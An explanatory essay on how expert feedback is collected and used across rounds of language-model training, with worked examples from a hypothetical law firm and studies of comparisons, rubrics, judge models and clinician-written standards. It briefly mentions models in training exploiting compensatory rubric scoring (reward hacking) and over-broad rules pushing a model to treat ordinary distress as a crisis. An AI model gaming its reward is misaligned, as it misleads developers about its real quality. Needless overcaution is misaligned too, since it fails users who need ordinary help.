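# Expert feedback in repeated rounds of AI model training: how it works, when it helps and how it fails

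## What an expert feedback loop is

An expert feedback loop trains an AI model in rounds. The model produces work, qualified people review it, and developers use the reviews to train the next version, which then produces new work for review. AI companies run these loops on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and hire lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals as reviewers. The practice belongs to a family of techniques called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers adopted these techniques because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but picking the better of two answers is much easier. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a core reason the method works is that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

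### One round, step by step

Suppose a law firm wants an AI assistant that writes short legal memos. (The firm, its lawyers and its numbers are hypothetical, and later sections reuse them in calculations.) A client asks, say, whether it may treat a delivery driver as an independent contractor, and the assistant answers in two pages. Three lawyers review its work: Ames, who practises tax law, Boyd, who practises employment law, and Cole, who handles contracts. The firm plans three rounds. In each round, the model writes two drafts for each of 100 new questions and each lawyer judges every pair, which makes 300 judgements a round and 900 in all. The firm also sets aside 50 more questions for testing.

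A language model assigns probabilities to text, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*. Given the words so far, it predicts the next fragment, and by repeating this it writes a whole answer. A model trained only on internet text may well continue a legal question with three more legal questions. Before the feedback loop starts, developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good answers (here, perhaps 500 memos from the firm's files) and adjust the model's internal numbers until answers like those become more probable. After this training by imitation, the assistant at least writes memos instead of more questions.

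The round starts when the model drafts two answers to the driver question. Ames reads both and notices that draft A applies a test the courts have abandoned, while draft B applies the current one but doesn't state its conclusion until the second page. Ames prefers B. The developers keep only a label, which is the judgement recorded in a form that training can use. A label may be a score or a corrected text, but in this firm it is a comparison, which records only that Ames preferred B to A.

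The developers can train the model directly on such labels. If Ames had rewritten the memo, they could add the new version to the examples the model learns to imitate. For comparisons, they can use a method such as direct preference optimisation, which makes B more probable relative to A. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a 2026 survey, divides training methods into direct ones like these and those that use a reward model.

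A reward model is a separate model that developers train to predict how the reviewers would score a new draft. The usual recipe gives each draft a number, r, and assumes that only the difference between two numbers matters:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a lawyer prefers B is 50%. It rises to 73% if B scores one point higher and 88% if B scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the 300 comparisons as closely as possible. The reward model can then score hundreds of thousands of drafts, far more than the 200 the lawyers read in a round.

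Reinforcement learning uses that volume. The model writes a batch of drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more probable and drafts like the low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats many times. No lawyer reads these drafts, so training at this stage depends entirely on the proxy score, the number that stands in for the quality the lawyers care about.

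Unchecked, this can push the model far from its starting point, where it already wrote competently. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the earlier model, which Lambert calls the reference model. The formula, which shubhamg's *Notes on RLHF* quotes from the book, is the score minus λ times a distance. For a single draft, one can estimate the distance as the logarithm of how many times more probable the draft is under the current model than under the reference model. If λ = 0.05, a draft with a score of 2.0 and a distance of 12 nets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A draft with a score of 1.8 and a distance of 2 nets 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, so training favours it despite its lower score. According to the same notes, many developers now drop the penalty when they train models to reason.

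The round ends with a test on the 50 questions held out of training, so the model cannot do well by memorising the answers. The old and new versions each write a memo on every question, and the lawyers choose between the two without knowing which version wrote which. If the new version wins 32 of the 50, that is decent but not overwhelming evidence of progress, since two equally good versions would give the new one at least 32 wins about 3% of the time. The test relies on people's judgments instead of the reward model's score because training aims to raise that score, so an increase would show only that training had met that aim.

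Then the new model drafts answers to the next 100 questions, and the lawyers start again, because labels on the old model's drafts are a poorer guide to drafts of a different kind. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes almost the same loop. The method first trains a reward model on grades of the starting model's outputs. At a fixed interval, such as every few hundred training steps, it samples new outputs from the latest version, collects new grades, updates the reward model and continues training from the current model. The "expert" in that experiment is another AI model, so the results are evidence about how the loop works but provide little evidence about lawyers.

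The loop is slower when people are part of it. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and puts the price of a smaller contract at roughly $500,000. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out the instructions, and hopes to see the model visibly improve by week four or five. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 such stages of collection. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

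### Who counts as an expert

Here, an expert is a person whose training or official post qualifies them to judge the work in question. A patent examiner's judgement, for example, carries weight partly because of the post. Someone who is an expert on one kind of work may not be an expert on another. Ames is an expert on tax memos, but may be just a careful reader of employment memos.

Researchers use the word "expert" much more loosely than this. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tests Russian-speaking models, required its experts to have relevant education, professional experience (its examples include lawyers with substantial practice) and familiarity with language models. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks for testing models, recruited people with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent experience and required them to pass a test on both the subject and the task. *Towards a Holistic and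 Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) calls three postgraduate students, paid $30 an hour, "expert annotators". That may be reasonable, since the students specialised in language processing and were checking parts of a language-processing system. But readers can infer little about annotators' qualifications from the label "expert-labelled" on a dataset.

Suppose the firm pays a second-year law student to grade a tax memo. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 labelling tasks in research on language technology, using a scale of expertise with legal and medical professionals at the top and students in a related field at a medium level. A medium grade seems right on average but unhelpful for any particular memo. The student can tell whether the memo answers the question, states its conclusion early and cites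 cases in the proper form, but can only guess whether it is right about the tax treatment of a partnership buyout. If the student grades against a model answer that Ames wrote, then Ames is the expert and the student is applying Ames's judgement. A preference for draft B looks the same in the training data whether the student knew, guessed or relied on Ames's answer. Published descriptions seldom help to separate these cases. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but any training they received for only 18.7%.

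Expert judgement is also only one source of feedback among several, and developers mix them.

Crowd ratings come from people whom a platform recruits for reliability rather than for knowledge of a field. Crowd workers in the same 2025 study of book-length texts needed to pass an English comprehension test and have a 90% approval rate and at least 500 accepted tasks. The researchers also hid questions with known answers among the real ones to catch inattention. These checks are a sensible way to find attentive readers, but they don't test for expertise in a field such as tax law.

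User ratings, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, come from whoever asked the question. They are plentiful and reflect real use, but a client who needs a memo usually lacks the expertise to tell when it is wrong.

AI-generated feedback comes from another model. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using principles that people wrote. This kind of feedback can overlap with expert feedback, because experts may set the standard by writing the principles or a rubric (a weighted list of criteria), while a judge model applies it to each draft.

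Automatic checks involve no opinion. A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one. A program could also confirm that every case cited in a legal memo exists, but a lawyer would usually have to judge whether each case supports the sentence that cites it.

### Why labs hire professionals, and what they pay

That last difference explains much of the hiring. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, recounts how the early chatbots depended on thousands of workers who wrote and rated replies. The resulting models sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a model can try code, check whether it runs and try again. No such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy. To create one, AI companies have paid professionals billions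 of dollars in total to spell out what good work in their field looks like.

Progress on routine tasks also increased the need for experts. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a test question distinguishes between leading models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what those models can do, and that ten thousand less expert people cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones in writing such questions. Their argument is about tests, but it seems to apply to training too. Almost anyone can label a pair of drafts when one is sound and the other is nonsense, but when both are fluent and one misreads a statute, a generalist's preference is close to random and of little use to the developers who paid for it.

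Labs mostly reach these people through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists brokers including Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor alone, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, has found part-time contract work for tens of thousands of professionals. Screening varies. For *Xpertbench* (2026), another collection of professional tasks, candidates took an exam in their field and then did a trial task, which a senior colleague reviewed. The writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya was interviewed by an AI system named Melvin, then had a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her first project stopped two days after she joined it, and the managers never told her whose model she was training.

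Advertised pay for experts varies widely. At the high end, recruiters offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October 2026, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily tally, put the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 at $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst. If a lawyer takes half an hour to review each pair of memos, the hypothetical firm needs 450 hours of review over its three rounds, which would cost $135,000 at the higher rate and $10,800 at the lower.

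Workers' actual earnings are harder to establish. Esposito and Zhang used the platform micro1's own records on more than 1,000 professionals and found that hourly pay averaged 15 to 25% above what they reported earning in their main job. The premium was 35 to 50% for the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and near zero for routine tasks. *No Last Mile* (2026), a theoretical paper on this market, predicts that pattern because few people can do the difficult work and many can do the rest. But an hourly premium is worth less when the hours are unpredictable. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). That averages about $133 each a day, which the top lawyer's rate would pay for twenty minutes of work. A screenwriter whose account Longreads (2026) excerpted was hired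 for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

### The argument for the loop

Labs spend this money on the strength of an argument that they rarely spell out. It has four premises:

1. Experts recognise good work in their field when they see it.
2. Their labels record that recognition.
3. Training transfers what the labels record to the model.
4. Repetition refines the result, because each round corrects faults that the last one left.

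If all four premises hold, the firm's assistant should, after its third round, write memos that Ames, Boyd and Cole would be content to sign. Each premise is plausible, but each depends on the ones before it. For example, if Ames overlooks an invented citation in draft B, the comparison counts in favour of a memo that contains one, the reward model may score similar memos highly, and further rounds could make the fault more common. The following sections test each premise, starting with what happens to Ames's judgement when it is turned into a label.

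## Turning a judgement into a training label

Ames preferred draft B of the memo on the delivery driver because draft A applied a test the courts have abandoned. Whether that reason reaches the model depends on the form the developers give Ames. Four forms are common, and Ames could complete any of them after the same reading of the drafts.

| Format | What Ames would record | What drops out | How training uses it |
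|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A: 4 out of 10; B: 7 out of 10 | The reasons, and what a 7 means to Ames | Fits a reward model to the numbers |
| Comparison | B is better than A | The reasons, how much better B is, and whether either is good | Fits a reward model to the choices, or adjusts the model directly |
| Rubric | Yes or no on each listed criterion, for each draft | Anything not on the list | Adds up the weights of the criteria met |
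| Free-text critique | A uses the old test; B is right, but its conclusion should come first | Little, until someone converts it | Needs converting into a corrected draft, a new pair or a criterion |

### Scores and comparisons

A score gives both an order (B above A) and a level (7 out of 10), so it seems the most informative of the short labels. But reviewers don't share a scale. If Boyd never goes above 6 and Cole rarely goes below it, a reward model fitted to their pooled scores partly learns who gave each score. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the case for comparisons to that observation.

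Judge models, the language models that grade outputs, have a similar weakness. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean court judgments into lists of the issues a good answer should cover. Several judge models then graded a sample of answers in two ways, by checking each issue and by giving one score from 0 to 10. The models agreed more closely when they checked each issue, even though they were given the court's full decision for the single score.

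Comparisons avoid the problem of scale by never asking for a number. The reward-model formula from the previous section, which turns them into numbers, is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Put another way, it gives each draft a strength, e^r, and takes the chance that B wins to be B's share of the combined strength:

P(B beats A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(A))

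Suppose the reward model scores B 1.1 points above A. The predicted odds that a lawyer prefers B are then about 3 to 1 (e^1.1 is about 3), a probability of 75%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the lawyer's actual choice. The penalty is 0.29 if the lawyer chose B and 1.39 if the lawyer chose A, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one. *CDRRM* (2026) gives the same formula as the basis of pairwise reward modelling.

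Because only the gap between the two scores counts, a pair of negligent memos and a pair of excellent ones can produce identical labels. The model also assumes that all drafts can be scored on a single scale. If B beats A 75% of the time and a third draft beats B 75% of the time, the gaps add up to 2.2 and the third draft should beat A 90% of the time.

Real preferences fit this only roughly. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has lawyers vote between the outputs of rival systems and converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess (a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.1 is about 191 Elo points). *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (De la Roche, 2025) reports one month's votes on four systems. Lawyers preferred system C to system A in 57% of votes, but the two ended up two Elo points apart, which predicts 50.3%. System A had beaten the weakest system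 by a wider margin than C had, which offset its loss to C when the votes were reduced to a single scale.

Direct preference optimisation puts the same pairs into the same formula without a separate reward model. It replaces r with β times the logarithm of the ratio between a draft's probability under the model in training and its probability under the frozen reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made B about 400 times more probable (a logarithm of 6) and A about 150 times less probable (a logarithm of −5). The gap is 0.1 × (6 + 5) = 1.1, which again predicts a 75% preference for B. Training adjusts the model itself so that these predictions fit the lawyers' choices. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this as replacing a reward on single outputs with a loss on pairs. The method is simpler, but it leaves the developers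 without a reward model to score drafts that no lawyer has compared.

### Rubrics, and who applies them

A rubric lets Ames say why. Suppose Ames writes three criteria for the driver memo: it applies the current test (weight 5), it states its conclusion on the first page (weight 3) and it cites authority for each step (weight 2). The reward is the weight of the criteria that a draft meets, divided by the total weight:

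reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Each s is 1 if the draft meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Draft B meets the first and third, so its reward is (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If draft A meets the second and third, it gets 0.5. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted average, but its judge model can give partial credit on each criterion.

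Much of the judgement lies in the choice of weights. If Ames had put 3 on the correct test and 5 on the early conclusion, draft A would have won by 0.7 to 0.5. A long list of criteria can also favour the wrong draft, even if no one intends it to. With the original weights and ten more one-point criteria about formatting, draft A could score 15 out of 20, or 0.75, while telling the client the wrong law. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark with a threshold that answers must reach, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because strength on one item makes up for failure on another. A model in training can also exploit compensatory scoring, as a later section describes.

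Rubrics can also penalise faults, and designers calculate the penalty in different ways. Suppose Ames adds a criterion with a weight of −4 for citing a case that doesn't exist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding a fault, so draft B would score 11/14, or 0.79, without an invented case and 7/14, or 0.50, with one. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, subtracts the points instead, so the same fault would lower draft B's score from 0.7 to 0.3. A bad enough answer can score below zero (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

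HealthBench shows how much time a rubric can save experts. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A judge model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Anybody can reuse the criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 of them, which would have taken physicians months.

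Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did the same for law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, and all the legal experts had law degrees. The professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work. For each task they also wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, 19,356 in total, with weights from −10 to 10. An answer fails if it lacks an item weighted 8 or more. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and independent experts who checked the finished criteria agreed with 93.9% of them.

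This division of labour depends on the judge model applying the criteria as the experts would. Akyürek and colleagues found that the better judge models matched experts about as well as experts matched each other, and *MeditronFO* (2026) reports much the same for physicians. That is a modest standard, since physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench verdicts that *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined. These checks also test only how well a judge applies the criteria, not whether the experts listed the right ones.

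The list also tends to leave out criteria that depend on judgement. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to be true or false, to cover a single point and to be objective enough that most readers would agree on it. That is sensible if a machine will do the checking. "Applies the current test" meets these requirements easily, but Ames may care more about "gives advice that a cautious partner would sign", which is harder to make fit.

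Training can use the same structure as tests like HealthBench and PRBench, with the judge model's total replacing the reward model's score. Developers can also have a model write the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a question with a reference answer and writes weighted criteria in four categories, from essential facts to common pitfalls. The expert may then contribute only the reference answer. Yang and colleagues note that much of this work assumes such rubrics are about as informative as those written by experts. That assumption seems safer for a physics problem than for a contract dispute, where lawyers may not agree on the reference answer.

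### Written criticism

Free text keeps the most, because Ames can mention a fault that nobody anticipated. Training can't add up paragraphs, though. Shan and Shao describe critiques as expressive but hard to reduce to a number. Someone has to convert them first, perhaps by rewriting the draft, so that the model can imitate the new version, or by turning a recurring complaint into a rubric criterion. (Professionals also leave corrections behind in the course of ordinary work, which raises separate problems.)

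Collecting more detailed feedback can take surprisingly little extra expert time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two long answers and also marked passages they disliked. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, against 419 for the comparison alone, presumably because most of the work was careful reading that a comparison needs anyway. The researchers built a further training pair from each disliked passage, which raised the average from one training pair per item to 10.4. Measured by time per training pair, the method is more than nine times as fast. But ten pairs from one reading are not equivalent to ten independent judgements, because if the annotator misunderstood the question, all ten may reflect the same mistake.

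### Rubrics and comparisons tested on the same lawyers

Developers seldom justify their choice between rubrics and comparisons, and until recently they had little to base it on. A fair test of the two formats requires knowing which output is better without using either format to decide. Yang and colleagues did this in May 2026 by creating the difference in quality themselves.

They took 30 tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, from BigLaw Bench, Harvey's private test set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three levels. Its instructions differed only in whether they asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years of practice thought the differences were realistic. The differences were also deliberately subtle. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the better answer in only 69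 of 100 pairs of excellent and good work, and 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate work.

The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Each lawyer alternated between scoring three answers against Harvey's rubric on one task and comparing three answers in pairs on the next. The judging took 242 hours, which the researchers value at about $48,500.

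| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons recovered the intended order better than rubrics did and took about 40% as long. The difference looks much larger in the third row, a correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one, than in the second, because pooling cancels out individual errors. Each pair of quality levels on a task received an average of 17 votes. If each vote is right 67% of the time and the votes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling did little for the rubrics, whose averaged scores still put two levels in the right order only 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

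One reason is that the criteria rarely distinguished between the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers on the same criterion, both received the same points about three quarters of the time. When the points differed, the better answer scored higher slightly more often than it scored lower. The total scores varied widely, so the lawyers weren't awarding full marks to everything, but the variation had little to do with the intended quality of the answers. Another set of rubrics might distinguish between them better.

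In the comparisons, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have got an almost perfect score. To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent answer but replaced the other answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

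The researchers then split the original advantage with a simple model, which assumes that being shorter hurts an answer exactly as much as being longer helps it:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Here L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. Solving gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54% in the main study. The estimate of Q is imprecise, with a margin of error running from 0.7 to 13.2 points. L may not all be bias, because a longer memo may cover an exception the client needs to know about, and rewriting an answer to a target length may change its quality. Still, a reward model trained on the original comparisons could score well using word count alone.

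Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the higher-quality answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, less often than any other group. They may have been less impressed by length, or they may have disagreed with the instructions about what excellent work looks like. There were only seven of them, so this is weak evidence about the effect of seniority.

All eight judge models that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order more often by comparing than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, got 89.0% right by comparing and 46.5% with rubrics. Much of GPT-5.4's problem was with penalties. Both the points it awarded and the points it deducted rose with quality, and removing the deductions raised the share of excellent–intermediate pairs in the right order from 37% to 83%. This matters because a judge model usually applies the criteria in rubric-based training.

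I would not conclude from this that developers should abandon rubrics.

Yang and colleagues trained no model, so they did not test which labels produce better memos. Their timings also exclude the time Harvey's experts had already spent writing the rubrics. Unlike votes, a rubric can show that a memo failed on the governing law. Lee and colleagues did train a model on itemised legal rubrics, and it reached correct conclusions on more issues but covered fewer issues.

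Developers can also turn comparisons into rubrics. Lv and colleagues argue that comparisons are cheaper than expert-written rubrics but too coarse to guide a model in writing a long report. They had 16 experts compare pairs of reports on more than 5,000 research questions, with at least three experts on each pair, and then trained a model to write rubrics. The model's main reward was +1 if its rubric ranked the experts' preferred report higher and −1 if it didn't. Its rubrics matched the experts' preferences better than generic rubrics did and improved the systems trained on them.

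In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators write a rubric, and a model scores answers against it (or fixed rules do, where the task allows). Pairs of answers with a clear gap in score become comparisons. An annotator then checks each pair, and the dataset includes only those where the annotator agrees with the score. This makes the labels more consistent but discards the cases in which a lawyer saw something the rubric missed.

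### How Harvey uses its lawyers' judgements

Harvey has used lawyers' judgements in several of these ways. The account below comes from Harvey, its business partners and an investment firm, all of which have a commercial interest in presenting the work favourably.

Harvey's early custom model relied on lawyers mainly as advisers and testers. OpenAI's customer story *Harvey* describes how the two companies added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (fragments of text) of US case law to a model, while Harvey's lawyers explained to the researchers how case-law research works. Lawyers from ten large firms then compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. Winston Weinberg, a co-founder of Harvey, said this was usually because the answer was longer and more complete. The length experiment in *JudgmentBench* makes that explanation less reassuring.

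The advantage didn't last. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (August 2024) still reported that the company's own models clearly beat public ones. Its *Expanding Harvey's Model Offerings* (May 2025) reported that seven general models, once fitted into Harvey's software, outperformed the system it had originally tested. Harvey opened its platform to models from Anthropic and Google, reasoning that better general models had made it much easier to adopt new ones. The post did not announce the custom model's retirement, but Harvey no longer had much reason to rely on one. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reported that general models' scores on the benchmark had risen from about 60% to 90%.

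Harvey's lawyers now vote on pairs of model outputs. De la Roche describes them reading both outputs, choosing one or declaring a tie, and writing down why. Three to ten lawyers review each pair, and they cast tens of thousands of votes a month. Staff sort the written reasons into four main groups (alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence), which keeps some of the information about the lawyers' reasoning that a vote alone would lose.

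In these posts Harvey presents the votes as a guide for its engineers and does not describe training a model on them. *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* (2026) gives an example involving EDGAR, the database of US company filings. Lawyers preferred Harvey's answers to those written by other lawyers only 29.5% of the time. After engineers reworked the system, using the human answers as their target, the figure rose to 50.9%. Grupen (2026) explains in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* that Harvey also uses lawyers' preferences to match outside models to tasks.

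In 2026 Harvey went back to training models. Gabe Pereyra, its other co-founder, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have made such training worthwhile for the first time. Harvey built its new model, Tenet, on one of these, China's Kimi K3, and this time used expert judgement in the training itself. The data combined public legal material, synthetic tasks and work by human experts, some of whom reviewed and fixed the synthetic tasks. Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 tasks, each with a short request from an imaginary partner, a file of client documents and an expert rubric averaging 50 criteria.

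A judge model, Kimi 2.6, graded each attempt. The reward combined the share of criteria met with a count of the legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score. It also included a small term that favoured shorter work among attempts at the same task, which should reduce the tendency towards longer work.

Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet, reports in *Post Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long Horizon Legal Work* that Tenet met every criterion 19.7% of the time on tasks Harvey had held out of training, against 10.8% for Kimi K3. The improvement is large, and the measure is demanding because one missed criterion fails the whole task. But a judge model applying rubrics produced both the reward and the test result, so a blind vote by lawyers would be stronger evidence that the work is better.

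The gains on other companies' tests are smaller than they first appear. Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on corporate-law tasks written by practising attorneys. But according to Harvey's appendix, the untrained Kimi K3 scores 67.5% when it runs in Harvey's software, so training would account for only about 6.5 of the 15.2 points. On the hardest legal questions in PRBench, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference that Harvey describes as not statistically significant.

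## Written standards and what they leave out

Developers also ask experts to write the rules that other people or models will use to judge drafts. Policymakers and senior clinicians usually do this work. If Boyd prefers the wrong draft when grading, the firm gets one bad label out of 900, but a bad rule from Boyd can distort every label that relies on it.

### How a written standard reaches the model

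Suppose Boyd, the employment lawyer, writes a rule that the firm's assistant must ask which state the work takes place in before advising on whether a worker is an employee. The rule has no effect until the developers use it. They can add it to the instructions for labellers, so that law students comparing two drafts prefer the one that includes the question. They can put it in the prompt of a judge model, which then scores thousands of drafts against it. Or Boyd can write example answers that follow the rule, and the model can learn to imitate them without being given the rule.

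The meaning of a rule can change at each of these steps. *AI Policy Projector* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the behaviour designers intend, the rules they manage to express and the behaviour the model shows. One of its examples is a rule that a model should recommend expert advice whenever a user asks "a medical question". The designers may have meant requests for medical advice, but the model may apply the rule to any question related to medicine, such as a student's question about who discovered penicillin.

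A judge model's verdict may also depend little on the rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand. Still, the failure rates are high enough that it would be unwise to assume a judge is applying Boyd's rule just because the rule is in its prompt.

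### Drafting rules without seeing their effects

One of the few documented attempts to have experts write such rules took place at OpenAI between January and April 2024. For *PolicyPad* (2026), Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed 19 online workshops over 15 weeks with nine mental-health clinicians, eight of whom had doctorates. The clinicians first sorted example user messages into categories, then drafted and voted on rules for how a model should reply.

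The clinicians had no model that followed their rules. One clinician pointed out that playing down a client's feelings can sometimes help, but that a model would struggle to tell when. The group therefore wrote a rule against doing so, but never found out what the rule did. Another clinician worried that a sensible-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". A model told never to play down feelings might, for instance, treat every bad day as a crisis. A human trainee would probably know the rule doesn't mean that, because they share the clinicians' background. The clinicians can't count on a model to do the same, so they need to see its replies to learn what their rules do in practice.

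Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, drew four principles from the same workshops:

1. Experts should be able to try out a model that follows the current draft.
2. They should work together in real time, because colleagues raise points that no individual had considered.
3. The draft should stay rough. The clinicians spent much of their time on wording that someone else, or a language model, could have tidied up later.
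4. Realistic scenarios should guide the discussion. When the clinicians read a message from a user with dark thoughts, they quickly listed what the model should find out, including how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had.

PolicyPad is a tool built on these principles. Experts write in a shared document, and each has a side panel for testing the draft on sample conversations. If an expert edits one of the model's replies, a second model suggests a rule that would have produced the edited version.

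Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler editor. The researchers checked which rules were missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published standards and from an earlite set of legal principles. Of the rules written with PolicyPad, 40 were new (51.9%), compared with 10 of those written with the simpler editor (18.2%). Many of the new rules were more specific about procedure. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer questions about what a user can do, but to refer the user to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Another wanted it to find out the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer.

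It is less clear that the rules were better. Experts from other groups rated the two sets about equally on coverage of important considerations and on how much they agreed with the rules. The groups also accepted every rule the tool suggested, so some of the novelty may have come from the tool's model.

More importantly, the simpler editor also let experts try out a model that followed their draft, so the experiment doesn't test the first principle. The case against drafting without such a model rests on the clinicians' complaints and the reasoning above, though that reasoning seems strong. Trying out a draft this way also may not show how a model trained on the same rules would behave, because the model in the side panel only read them in its prompt.

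### What OpenAI's clinicians wrote and rated

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger programme, which combined written standards with grading. The standards, which OpenAI calls "taxonomies", are detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are ideal or undesired. OpenAI uses them to train and evaluate models. Outside mental-health experts reviewed the definitions.

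More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors took part over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, which can serve as example answers. Others analysed or rated different models' replies, or gave general advice. OpenAI released the updated model on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated model with older ones by reviewing more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations.

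| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Replies that met OpenAI's standard in an automated test, August GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated results show larger improvements. In the first row, failures fell from 73% to 8% on the automated test, a drop of about 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two columns use different older models as baselines, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated test overstates the improvement. But that test measures compliance with the same document that guided the training, so the clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the replies improved, even though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

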